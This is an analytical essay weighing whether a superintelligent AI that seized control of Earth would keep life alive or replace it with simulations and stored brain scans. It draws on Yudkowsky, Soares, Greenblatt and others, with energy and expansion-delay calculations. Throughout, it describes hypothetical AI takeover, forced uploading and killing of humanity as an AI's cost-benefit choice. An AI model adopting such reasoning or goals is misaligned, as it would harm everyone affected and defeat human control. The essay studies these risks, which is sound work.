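An AI powerful enough to take control of the Earth would have to do something with the life on it. People who discuss this usually imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with goals its makers did not intend and nobody able to stop it. If it had no interest in life at all, it would probably destroy most organisms as a side effect of building things. But even if it had some interest in life, one argument concludes that it would clear the Earth anyway and keep life in computers. The argument has four premises:

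1. The AI has some reason to keep life.
2. A computed version of life serves that reason.
3. The computed version is cheaper than the living one.
4. The AI acts on the difference.

A computed version can be a running simulation or a stored scan that nobody runs. The energy figures make the third premise much more plausible for a brain than for a forest. The other three premises depend mainly on the AI's goals.

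### A curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. He predicted that a maximally curious AI would scan everyone, destroy their bodies as an inconvenience, and run many low-fidelity simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Then it would lose interest and take the Earth apart. He compared the simulated people to citizens in the game SimCity, who are modeled as little more than preferences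 about traffic.

Musk gave a fuller version of his argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI would find humans the most interesting use of their atoms. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He said an AI that eliminated humanity would gain a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop.

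This is a reasonable answer to Patel, but not to Alexander. A stored scan would keep much of the information, and a good enough simulation would show how people might develop. Musk's argument supports the first premise but does not settle the second.

### Life as its own cheapest computer

Some people on internet forums draw the opposite conclusion from an AI's interest in life, and argue that the AI would leave life running. In their view, the biosphere holds the results of an enormous computation, billions of years of evolution, and stores them without using the AI's resources. An AI with almost any goal could use that information, because it includes a huge number of chemical methods that work. They argue that nothing else could store or compute it with so few resources.

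The claim about computing is strong, because simulating the reactions in every cell would take vastly more power than the biosphere uses.

The claim about storage is weaker, because most of the biosphere's 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA are copies of one another. Suppose that there are ten million species with a billion base pairs each. At 2 bits per base pair, one genome from every species takes

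10^7 × 10^9 × 2 = 2 × 10^16 bits

or about twice as much as the wiring of one human brain. A thousand genomes per species, to capture some of the differences between individuals, would take as much as the wiring of about 2,400 people. This leaves out everything that organisms pass on outside their DNA, but it is a very small archive for a planet.

The information stored in living things also changes over time. Genes mutate, species die out, and a forest left alone for a thousand years becomes a different forest. An AI that wanted a record of life as it is now would therefore do better to make one than to rely on living things to preserve it. If it wanted to see how life changes next, it would have a reason to let life continue, but only for as long as it expected to learn something worth the land and sunlight that life uses.

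### Whether the AI would have a reason

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would kill everyone, doubt that it would be curious in Musk's sense. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the book's website, they argue that an AI can get the benefits of curiosity without feeling curious or enjoying finding things out. It can estimate how valuable a piece of information is likely to be and look for it when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. It can also learn from experience that odd things are often worth a quick look.

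In one thought experiment, an AI that controls a billion galaxies wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one for the rest of time. An AI that studied life in this way would stop once further study was no longer worth the resources. Some forum writers think it could keep studying for billions of years, because human history offers clues about what aliens might be like. Others reply that a single generation of humans would provide plenty of data, and that the AI could learn more about aliens by studying other AIs.

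Even an AI that enjoyed novelty might not choose humans as its source. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that it could build more fascinating minds from the same matter. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they argue that an AI that wanted diverse advice could design minds much more varied than people. Musk's point about variety partly answers this, because an AI that collected kinds of minds might still want one example of ours.

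An AI might also preserve life because it cares about living things. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that training on human writing could leave AIs with a slight concern for humanity. The essay compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe.

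Soares is much less hopeful. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. A commenter put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Neither figure rests on measurements, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about the goals of such AIs.

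The first premise still seems easier to accept than the others, because any one of several reasons would be enough. But an AI with only a weak reason to keep life may be satisfied with something that is hardly life at all. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He expects that it would then make an optimised facsimile of them, which he counts as killing the originals.

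### What each reason requires

Whether the second premise is true depends on why the AI wants life, because each reason requires a different kind of fidelity.

| Reason to keep life | Fidelity required | Simulation | Stored scan | Living original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about general principles | typical behaviour, often at a coarse level | serves, after enough experiments | useful as data | needed at first |
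| Search for useful biochemistry | right responses to untested molecules and mutations | serves only with accurate chemistry | genomes serve, with a laboratory | samples serve |
| Care for minds | enough for consciousness, and perhaps for one particular person | disputed | preserves at most the chance of a later life | serves |
| A bargain with others | whatever the other party checks | depends on the bargain | may serve | serves, unless the bargain is for a copy |
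| Insurance against error | unknown in advance | serves poorly | serves partly | serves best |

An AI studying how people or food webs behave in general doesn't need any particular person or forest. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Alexander suggests that dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations might be more efficient. The AI would probably need living subjects at first, as the makers of today's AI virtual cells do, but a set of laboratories could supply them, so it would not need the rest of the biosphere.

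**Biochemistry.** A search for useful enzymes or drugs needs far more detail. A reaction-level model needs measured rates and an atom-level model needs a very accurate force field, so making an enzyme and testing it may often be the easiest way to learn what it does. An AI that valued life for its biochemistry would therefore have more reason to keep an archive of genomes and a laboratory than a simulated biosphere or a wild one. It would first have to collect the species, including the undescribed ones.

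An AI that cares about minds might not want an accurate copy of them even if it could make one. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85% expected an AI with partly human-friendly goals to simulate low-fidelity humans who praise its work all day. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out in obscurity, and that many would alter the parasites whose larvae eat their hosts alive. An AI with a similar drive might remove people's loneliness, or their music. Such changes would be easier to make in software than in living bodies.

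The AI might keep life as part of a bargain, because somebody else would reward it for doing so. If an alien civilisation wanted a record of the Earth, a stored scan would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say the most plausible way they know for humans to go on living after an AI takeover is for the AI to sell them to aliens, who would keep digital copies of them in a zoo.

Other bargains would give an AI a reason to preserve the original life, not just copies of it. *Message to Any Future AI* (Alexey Turchin, 2021) is an open letter to AIs that may be deciding whether to kill humanity. Turchin argues that such an AI can't rule out being in a simulation run to test how it treats its creators. A tester would presumably want to know whether the people lived, and might not be satisfied with scans that the AI took by force. Christiano thinks arguments for cooperation are quite strong when so little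 is at stake for the AI, while Soares thinks such hopes are confused. Turchin estimates a chance of about 1% that his letter or a better one would make an unsafe AI safer.

Turchin also argues that an uncertain AI should spare humans as insurance, because it may later find a use for them that it didn't foresee. It could still kill them later if it spared them now, but killing them would be irreversible. He extends this argument to the planet, which may be one of the most unusual in the universe. Since nobody knows which information will turn out to be critical, he argues, the AI should keep all of it.

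One reply is that the AI could make killing reversible by keeping everyone's genome and connectome in a few yottabytes of cold storage (a yottabyte is 10^24 bytes) and recreating people if it ever needed them. That figure is about right, since 1,000 terabytes of wiring data per person comes to about 8 yottabytes for eight billion people. Turchin accepts a version of this as a last resort, asking an AI that has to kill people to wait as long as it can and to freeze or scan their brains first.

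But a scan can be relied on only for the needs its maker thought of, because a copy is faithful only for a stated list of outputs and disturbances. An AI guarding against surprises can't write that list. The original is therefore better than any copy, and the best policy would be to keep both.

### Consciousness, identity and consent

If the AI cares about minds, a simulation serves its purpose only if the simulated people have experiences. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. David Chalmers supported this view with a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behavior never changes, and it is hard to believe that their experience could gradually fade without their noticing.

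John Searle disagreed, pointing out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical connections inside a system, think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect brain simulation.

More fidelity can't resolve this dispute, because an accurate emulation of a person would insist that it was conscious whichever side was right, just as the original would. But if Chalmers is right, fidelity matters a great deal. An emulation of a brain would be conscious, while a SimCity citizen or a chatbot trained on someone's diary might have no experiences at all. An AI that cared only about how people behave would have no reason to use the extra computing needed to emulate their brains.

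Whether a copy is the same person is a separate question. In the comments under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reader had no interest in being restored from a frozen brain, because the result might be more like a twin who branched off later than usual. Another thought that a superintelligence could recover the mind itself if enough traces survived in the positions of the molecules. *Reading the Unreadable* makes a similar case for preserving brains, arguing that future technology might infer a brain's missing pieces from the structure that remains. It compares this to reading damaged scrolls with X-ray scans.

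Reconstructing a person this way works only if the surviving traces are consistent with only one brain. Otherwise the AI would be guessing, like the model trained on a diary, and might produce a person who never lived.

Suppose a perfect scan does no harm, so the original person walks away while an emulation starts to run. There are now two people with the same memories, and the one with the body would probably still consider being killed a harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to argue that strict identity matters less than the continuity of memory and character. People who accept that view have less reason to object to uploading, but many people don't accept it.

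Consent offers a way to classify the outcome without first solving the puzzle. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. If an AI scanned everyone, destroyed their bodies and ran the emulations, the result could count as human extinction or survival, depending on what each person would think of it. This definition seems sensible because it leaves the decision to the people affected, but it is hard to apply because an AI could shape the emulations' opinions and then report that they approve.

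Options that need less computing fail this test more clearly. If nobody ever runs a stored scan, the person has no further life, whatever the scan contains. One comment under the LessWrong essay describes an AI that skips scanning, keeps genetic data and internet archives, and restarts humanity at a more convenient time. Humanity would have a future, but everyone now alive would be killed.

### Whether the AI would act on the difference

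Suppose that a copy serves the AI's purpose and is cheaper. The AI would still keep the living original if

value of original − value of copy > cost of original − cost of copy

with everything measured by the AI's own goals. The argument therefore needs more than a cheap copy. It needs an AI that sees little extra value in the original.

An example from the comments under Greenblatt's post shows that even a slight concern for humans could determine what an AI does. The AI in the example counts each human it kills as −1 and each star it can use for itself as +1,000, so killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. Eight million stars are a tiny part of the reachable universe but worth much more than the solar system, so the AI would spare everyone and expand elsewhere. But if it didn't count forced uploading as killing, the same values would allow it to scan everyone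 and use the Earth.

Some people expect the AI to leave the Earth alone because it would gain too little from taking it, just as few people pick up every penny they pass. The usual reply is that an AI able to take 99% of what humans need could also take the last 1%, and would have no reason to stop unless its goals gave it one. Sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a small share of the resources the AI could use, but an AI that preferred to spare it could still want those extra resources more.

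Greenblatt lists several ways a small motive to keep people alive could fail. The AI might be so impatient that it saw even a short delay as a large loss. Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to such a tiny priority, as happens in most human organisations. He puts the probability of these failures at about 20%, which leaves around a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

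The same failures count against the argument for computed life. An AI in a desperate race might not stop to scan eight billion brains, and one that neglected tiny priorities would neglect the archive too. Timing is also a problem, because an AI would want the Earth's materials most early on, when it might not yet be able to scan brains well. By the time scanning was easy, it might have so much material from elsewhere that it hardly needed the Earth. The AI could get round this by freezing or chemically preserving brains early and scanning them later.

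The AI could prefer scans for security reasons, even if they took more resources. Soares points out that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, while a stored scan can't build anything. A commenter replied that an advanced AI would have the resources for several superintelligent guards per human. That would probably be enough for an AI with secure control, but not for one still fighting for it.

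Whether an AI would keep life in computers also depends on its character. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) proposes that designers aim for a superintelligence that is humble, cautious and multilateral. An AI like that would doubt its own judgement that a copy was good enough. It would have good reason to doubt a copy of the biosphere, because there is no second Earth to compare it with. Reliably building such an AI, if anyone can, is a much harder problem than proposing one.

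### Animals, plants and ecosystems

Nearly all of this debate is about humans, and its conclusions often don't carry over to other life. Greenblatt notes that a very small motive to keep people alive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans while the people lived in a shelter or as uploads. He ranks preserving the Earth as taking the most resources, keeping physical humans alive as taking fewer, and keeping uploads as taking the fewest. Concern for humans would therefore protect the biosphere only if the AI also respected people's wishes for it, or if the survivors had enough resources to protect some of it themselves.

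*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* argues that nature would not recover after an AI catastrophe, because forests, fungi and bacteria use the same sunlight and atoms that a superintelligence would want. People sometimes take comfort in the idea that nature would recover once humans were gone, but that idea fits a nuclear war better, since a war does not leave behind a competitor that keeps expanding.

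Animals with brains fit the argument best. If emulated humans can be conscious, emulated mice probably can too. But no one can ask a mouse whether, on reflection, it would accept uploading. An AI that cared about animals' experiences might also object to a faithful copy of the wild, where many animals starve or die of parasites. It might instead keep fewer animals and make them contented, which would save computing but preserve very little of how they live now.

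Plants, fungi and microbes have no brains to emulate, so caring about minds gives an AI no direct reason to keep them. Their biochemistry is a better reason, because microbes have a much wider range of chemical abilities than animals do. The four premises leave out the option of freezing seeds, spores and bacterial cultures, which preserves real organisms without any computing. The AI can revive many of them for tests. An AI searching for useful enzymes would do better with frozen samples than with a simulation or a rainforest.

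An ecosystem is harder to preserve by freezing than a genome is. Genomes don't record which animals eat which, how many of each there are or what the soil is like, so an AI that revived every species would still have to rebuild those relationships. A cohort model like Madingley might satisfy an AI that was curious about food webs, but it would be useless to one that valued particular species or valued nature for being wild.

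Leaving the Earth alone would not be enough for that last AI either. In *Humanity*, an article from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Karim Jebari says that without humans the biosphere will end in about a billion years. He argues that if industrial civilisation continues, it could possibly extend the biosphere's life. A superintelligence that valued the biosphere for its own sake could do this instead, but it would have to look after living organisms for far longer than they could last by themselves.

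## Whether simulating life is cheaper for an AI than leaving it alone

An AI that had taken control of the Earth, and saw some use in keeping people, would have at least four options. It could leave the planet intact, move people into shelters and use everything else, run emulations of them, or store scans of their brains without running them. Running a simulation takes power, scanning takes equipment and time, and living things occupy land, matter and sunlight that the AI could use. Each option may also delay the AI's expansion into space, and a patient AI would lose far more from that delay than from the other demands on its resources.

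The table compares the options for eight billion people. The delays are guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, or follow from his guesses.

| Option | Running cost | Scanning cost | Likely delay | What the AI gives up on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth intact | none | none | under a year | the planet's matter and 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight |
| Shelters | 8 × 10^11 watts for the bodies alone | none | under a month | some land and building material |
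| Emulations | 5 × 10^10 watts at White's efficiency | $100 billion per person at today's prices | about two days | very little |
| Stored scans | almost none | the same as for emulations | about two days | very little |

The shelters would also need power for food, heating and fresh air. If each person needed 2,500 watts in total, the shelters would use about as much power as the whole world does now.

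### Earth's share of the sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance faster argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) attacks this claim. He assumes that an AI would surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere or swarm. If the Earth has radius *r* and is at distance *d* from the Sun, its share of the sunlight is

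*r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

so leaving a gap for the Earth would cost the AI less than a billionth of its income. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

He also doubts that humans could trade for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the theory assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to glue factories because their work was worth less than their hay. To keep the sunlight through trade, humans would have to produce more value from it than the AI could.

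Commenters replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. They also argued that sending $77 to everyone on Earth would cost him over $600 billion, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth, and that an AI that could reach other stars would be giving up a share of its income smaller by a factor of perhaps 10^20.

These replies would matter if the AI had some wish to keep the Earth, but Yudkowsky was arguing about an AI that had none. He seems clearly right that size alone won't protect us, though his argument applies much less to an AI with a small wish to keep people alive.

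Leaving a gap in the collectors so that sunlight reaches the Earth would also take ongoing work. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an essay on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap would not stay lined up with the planet by itself. They add that the collectors would give off infrared radiation, which would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

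### What a delay costs

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sparing the planet would delay the AI's expansion into space. The AI would start out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. If it held back, some galaxies would move too far away for it to reach.

Bostrom (2003) made the idea of delay costs well known in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper about the energy that stars pour into empty space while nobody uses it. The expansion of the universe adds a permanent loss. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year per year, and the volume within it grows with the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses a fraction of about

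3 / (1.65 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or three or four of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. The fraction is about the same for slower ships, since their range and its yearly shrinkage fall in proportion.

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that sparing the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth. At the rate above, a billionth corresponds to five and a half years of delay and a trillionth to about two days. His estimates are therefore claims about how quickly an AI could work, and nobody has a good way to check them.

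Once the AI had spread, humanity's upkeep would hardly matter. The reachable galaxies contain around 10^22 stars, give or take a factor of ten, so giving humanity a star of its own would use about 10^-22 of the total. Delaying the AI's spread by a month would lose it over 100 billion times more.

Letting sunlight reach the Earth would barely delay the AI. If launching probes to every reachable galaxy takes six hours of the Sun's full output, leaving the Earth its share would add ten microseconds. The longer delay would come earlier, while the AI was building its first factories and had to keep the Earth habitable or find its materials elsewhere.

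### Whether a billionth is a small price

In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimated that once the AI was securely in power, keeping people physically alive would take 1 to 1,000 times the resources of uploading them. A critic doubted this because keeping people alive for generations sounded vastly more demanding than storing them "on ice". Greenblatt answered that delay would account for most of the resources lost either way, and that the AI would have to round people up whether it meant to house them or scan them.

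The critic asked whether the AI would build its first solar collectors out of the Earth, or start more slowly with the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt suggested that it could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume. He thought even sparing the whole Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. The critic accepted that this delay would lose only a small fraction of the galaxies, but replied that it was still a lot of galaxies.

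The critic's point is stronger than it looks. With 10^22 reachable stars, a year's delay loses about 1.8 × 10^12 of them, or 150 billion a month. For each of eight billion people, that is about 19 stars a month, or about 230 a year. The AI in the earlier example counted killing everyone as no worse than losing eight million stars. A delay of two and a half minutes loses that many, so that AI would kill everyone if sparing them took a month.

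Greenblatt instead means an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humans, however much that turned out to be. People sometimes behave this way, as when they give a fixed share of their income to charity. At other times they set a limit on what they will pay for something and lose interest if it costs more. A billionth is reassuring only if the AI cares about people in the first way, and the size of the universe doesn't make that more likely.

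A patient AI might also have its own reasons to wait. If a year of research made its probes faster by one part in five billion, it would gain more galaxies than it lost by waiting. It might then give up very little by sparing people during that year.

### Three cases in watts

We can use these figures to compare how much energy it would take to run three simulations: everyone alive at the level of neurons, one square kilometre of rainforest at the level of reactions, and the whole biosphere at the level of reactions.

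For the people, the cheapest method updates synapses only after a spike:

8 × 10^9 people × 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s = 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP/s

For the forest, suppose that a square kilometre holds 60,000 tonnes of plants and that a tenth of this is living tissue, the rest being mostly dead wood. That makes 6 × 10^21 cubic micrometres of living tissue. At the rate for *E. coli*, 10^17 FLOP/s for each cubic micrometre, the forest takes

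6 × 10^21 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^38 FLOP/s

This estimate leaves out the soil and the animals. Plant cells may also need less computing than bacteria of the same volume, because much of a plant cell is water. But even a thousandfold error would not change the result.

| What the AI simulates | FLOP/s | Watts on Rubin chips | Watts at White's efficiency | Watts for the living original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
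| Everyone alive, neurons | 2.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^11 |
| A square kilometre of forest, reactions | 6 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^27 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^8 |
| The biosphere, reactions | 3 × 10^45 to 2 × 10^47 | 5 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^36 | 6 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^30 | 1.7 × 10^17 |

The last column gives the power that people's bodies use and the sunlight that falls on the forest and the Earth. At White's efficiency, the emulated people would use a sixteenth as much power as living ones. The simulated forest would use 60 trillion times as much power as the real forest receives in sunlight, or about 70,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On Rubin chips, simulating the forest would take the output of more than 20 Suns.

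For people, whether emulation takes less power than keeping them alive depends heavily on the hardware. To emulate a person on the 100 watts a living body uses, a computer would have to do 3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about 45 times Ho and colleagues' ceiling for ordinary 32-bit chips. If a sheltered person needs 2,500 watts, the computer would have to reach only about twice that ceiling to match it. Emulations therefore use less power than shelters only if the AI has hardware more efficient than any ordinary chip, or finds that it can use much lower precision.

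### Where simulation stops being cheaper than sunlight

If the AI takes the Earth apart, it can also use the sunlight that the planet receives. At White's efficiency, that would buy

1.7 × 10^17 watts × 5 × 10^16 FLOP per joule = 8.5 × 10^33 FLOP/s

Computers powered by all of the Earth's sunlight could supply about 8,500 FLOP/s for each of the Earth's roughly 10^30 cells. A simple agent that takes one step a minute needs about 280 FLOP/s, so the AI could run one for every cell with about 3% of the sunlight. Running a fly-like brain for every insect would take about half a percent. Simulating the reactions in every cell would take at least 350 billion times more computing than all of the sunlight could power.

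Simulating the biosphere therefore breaks even at a level of detail somewhere between simple agents and chemistry. Any coarser model uses less energy than the sunlight it frees. At Ho and colleagues' 32-bit ceiling, the break-even level is lower. Simulating insect brains would take nearly four times the Earth's sunlight, but simulating all animals as simple agents would still take almost none.

If an AI emulated only humanity, the Earth's sunlight would provide 21 million watts per person, enough for about 10^24 FLOP/s at White's efficiency. That is enough to simulate every neuron and synapse, and the concentrations of neuromodulators in cubes a micrometre wide. Simulating the molecules inside each synapse would take over a million times more computing. So whether emulating humanity would use less energy than leaving it the Earth's sunlight could depend on how much chemistry a faithful brain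 emulation needs, which neuroscientists don't yet know.

An AI would save far less sunlight by scanning people if the alternative was to house them in shelters, which would use 2,500 watts per person. Simulating neuromodulators would be enough to make the emulations use more power than the shelters, at 40,000 watts each.

### An AI still confined to Earth

These comparisons assume computers far better than today's, but an AI that had just taken over might have only chips like the ones we have now. Just holding a brain model in memory on those chips would take 24 million watts. Eight billion models would take 2 × 10^17 watts, which is ten thousand times the world's power use and slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

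Scanning would be an even bigger obstacle. At $100 billion per person, scanning everyone would cost 8 × 10^20 dollars, or several million years of the world's economic output. An AI-run economy would surely lower the price, but the price would have to fall enormously before scanning became a cheap way to clear the planet.

Living people don't need to be scanned and already get their energy from sunlight, so on these terms an early AI should prefer them to emulations. But an early AI has only the Earth, so a billionth of its long-run resources could be a large part of what it owns now. Shelters would then be a natural compromise, since even at 2,500 watts per person they would use about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight.

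Some people think the most efficient course is to digitise everyone, use the Earth straight away, and run the scans or rebuild the bodies when it is more convenient. This seems right for a patient AI with fast scanners. An AI without fast scanners could preserve everyone's brains and scan them later. It could store them easily, since they would all fit in a cube about 220 metres wide. It would then have to delay using the Earth only until it had collected and preserved the brains.

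By this route, storing a person's scan takes nearly as many resources in total as running it as an emulation, because collecting and scanning people uses most of them. Greenblatt therefore expects an AI that has made uploads to run them if it has any motive to do so. This makes it less likely that saving resources would be reason enough to keep people in storage forever.

### An impatient AI

The delay costs so far assume that the AI values a galaxy equally whether it gets it now or in ten billion years. An AI that preferred sooner to later would see things very differently. If it discounted the future by a fraction *d* per year, a short delay of *t* years would cost it about

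*d* × *t*

of everything it valued. At 3% a year, a month's delay costs 0.25%, over 100 million times more than it costs a patient AI.

The Redwood Research notes suggest that a very small motive to keep people alive may fail if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. Even an AI with a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, which would be extremely patient by human standards, would lose a millionth from that delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, because much of what it wanted would lose value before the takeover was complete. It might also be more willing to make a deal with humans.

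For an impatient AI, the best option is whichever takes the least time. The power each option uses as it runs would also matter more to it, because it cares about the power it has this year. It might keep a few thousand people, or a few thousand scans, and decide that eight billion would take too long.

Competition can have a similar effect on a patient AI. Suppose that alien civilisations start out about a billion light years apart, expand at nearly the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. By waiting a year, the AI would lose about one part in 300 million of what it could otherwise claim, some 17 times more than it would lose from the expansion of the universe alone. Delay would matter far more if the AI had a rival on Earth, because a head start of a few days could decide which of them got most of the solar system.

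### An AI with many stars

*Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could spread through the universe, describes earlier work showing that a small fraction of one solar system is enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. It also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's worry that competition would push settlers to use up far more of the resources they find.

An AI that had spread in this way could run emulations with a tiny fraction of its computing power. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, estimates that solar panels around one star could power about 10^42 operations per second. That is a twentieth of the figure at White's efficiency, but still enough to emulate everyone alive 400 trillion times over. The entry uses a lower figure of 10^16 operations per second for a human-equivalent mind, but says this probably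 would not be enough to simulate each synapse faithfully.

At White's efficiency, simulating even the chemistry of the biosphere takes the power of 160 to 10,000 stars. A patient AI with 10^22 stars to gain loses about 57,000 of them for every second it delays, so running this simulation forever would use fewer stars than it loses in one second of delay, and far fewer than it would lose by sparing the Earth for a year. Measured by delay instead of sunlight, the break-even level of detail is somewhere between reactions and atoms, because an atom-level simulation of the biosphere would take at least 2.5 × 10^17 stars, which is what the AI would lose in about 140,000 years of delay.

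Light takes years to travel between stars, so a biosphere simulation spread over hundreds of them could not run in real time. The AI could run it around a single star instead, but each simulated year would take 160 to 10,000 years.

The harder problem is determining the starting state. Before it used up the Earth, the AI would have to record the biosphere and measure how its reactions work. If that took longer than the delay from leaving the Earth alone, the AI would do better to leave it alone. For an AI with this much computing power, the choice depends on how fast it can measure a living planet, and energy use hardly matters.

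### When a crude copy is enough

The enormous computing demands of simulating chemistry would protect life from an AI that lacked those resources only if the AI needed the chemistry. For many purposes, a very crude copy would do. An AI interested in how food webs behave could run the Madingley model at White's efficiency on 3 × 10^-8 watts, whereas a faithful simulation of a forest would need 10^22 watts.

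One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI explaining why it won't spare the Earth. The AI says that simulations would suit its research just as well and that it can optimise them heavily. It plans to run them on the equivalent of a few square kilometres of the Sun and reset the people to 1999. Three square kilometres of the Sun's surface give off about 2 × 10^14 watts, enough at White's efficiency to emulate everyone alive about 4,000 times over. This AI would have no reason to simulate the chemistry of a human body, and the same power would not be enough to do so for even one.

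The amount of computing needed to simulate chemistry is a better protection for life when the AI wants to see how real organisms respond to things nobody has tested on them, because testing the organisms themselves would take far fewer resources. But the AI might need only laboratory samples, or a forest in a space habitat, which could live on the same 200 million watts of sunlight per square kilometre as a forest on Earth. All living things together make up about a third of a billionth of the planet's mass. An AI could therefore decide to keep life in its physical form and still take the Earth apart, unless it also wanted the oceans, the climate and the wild populations that have nowhere else to live.
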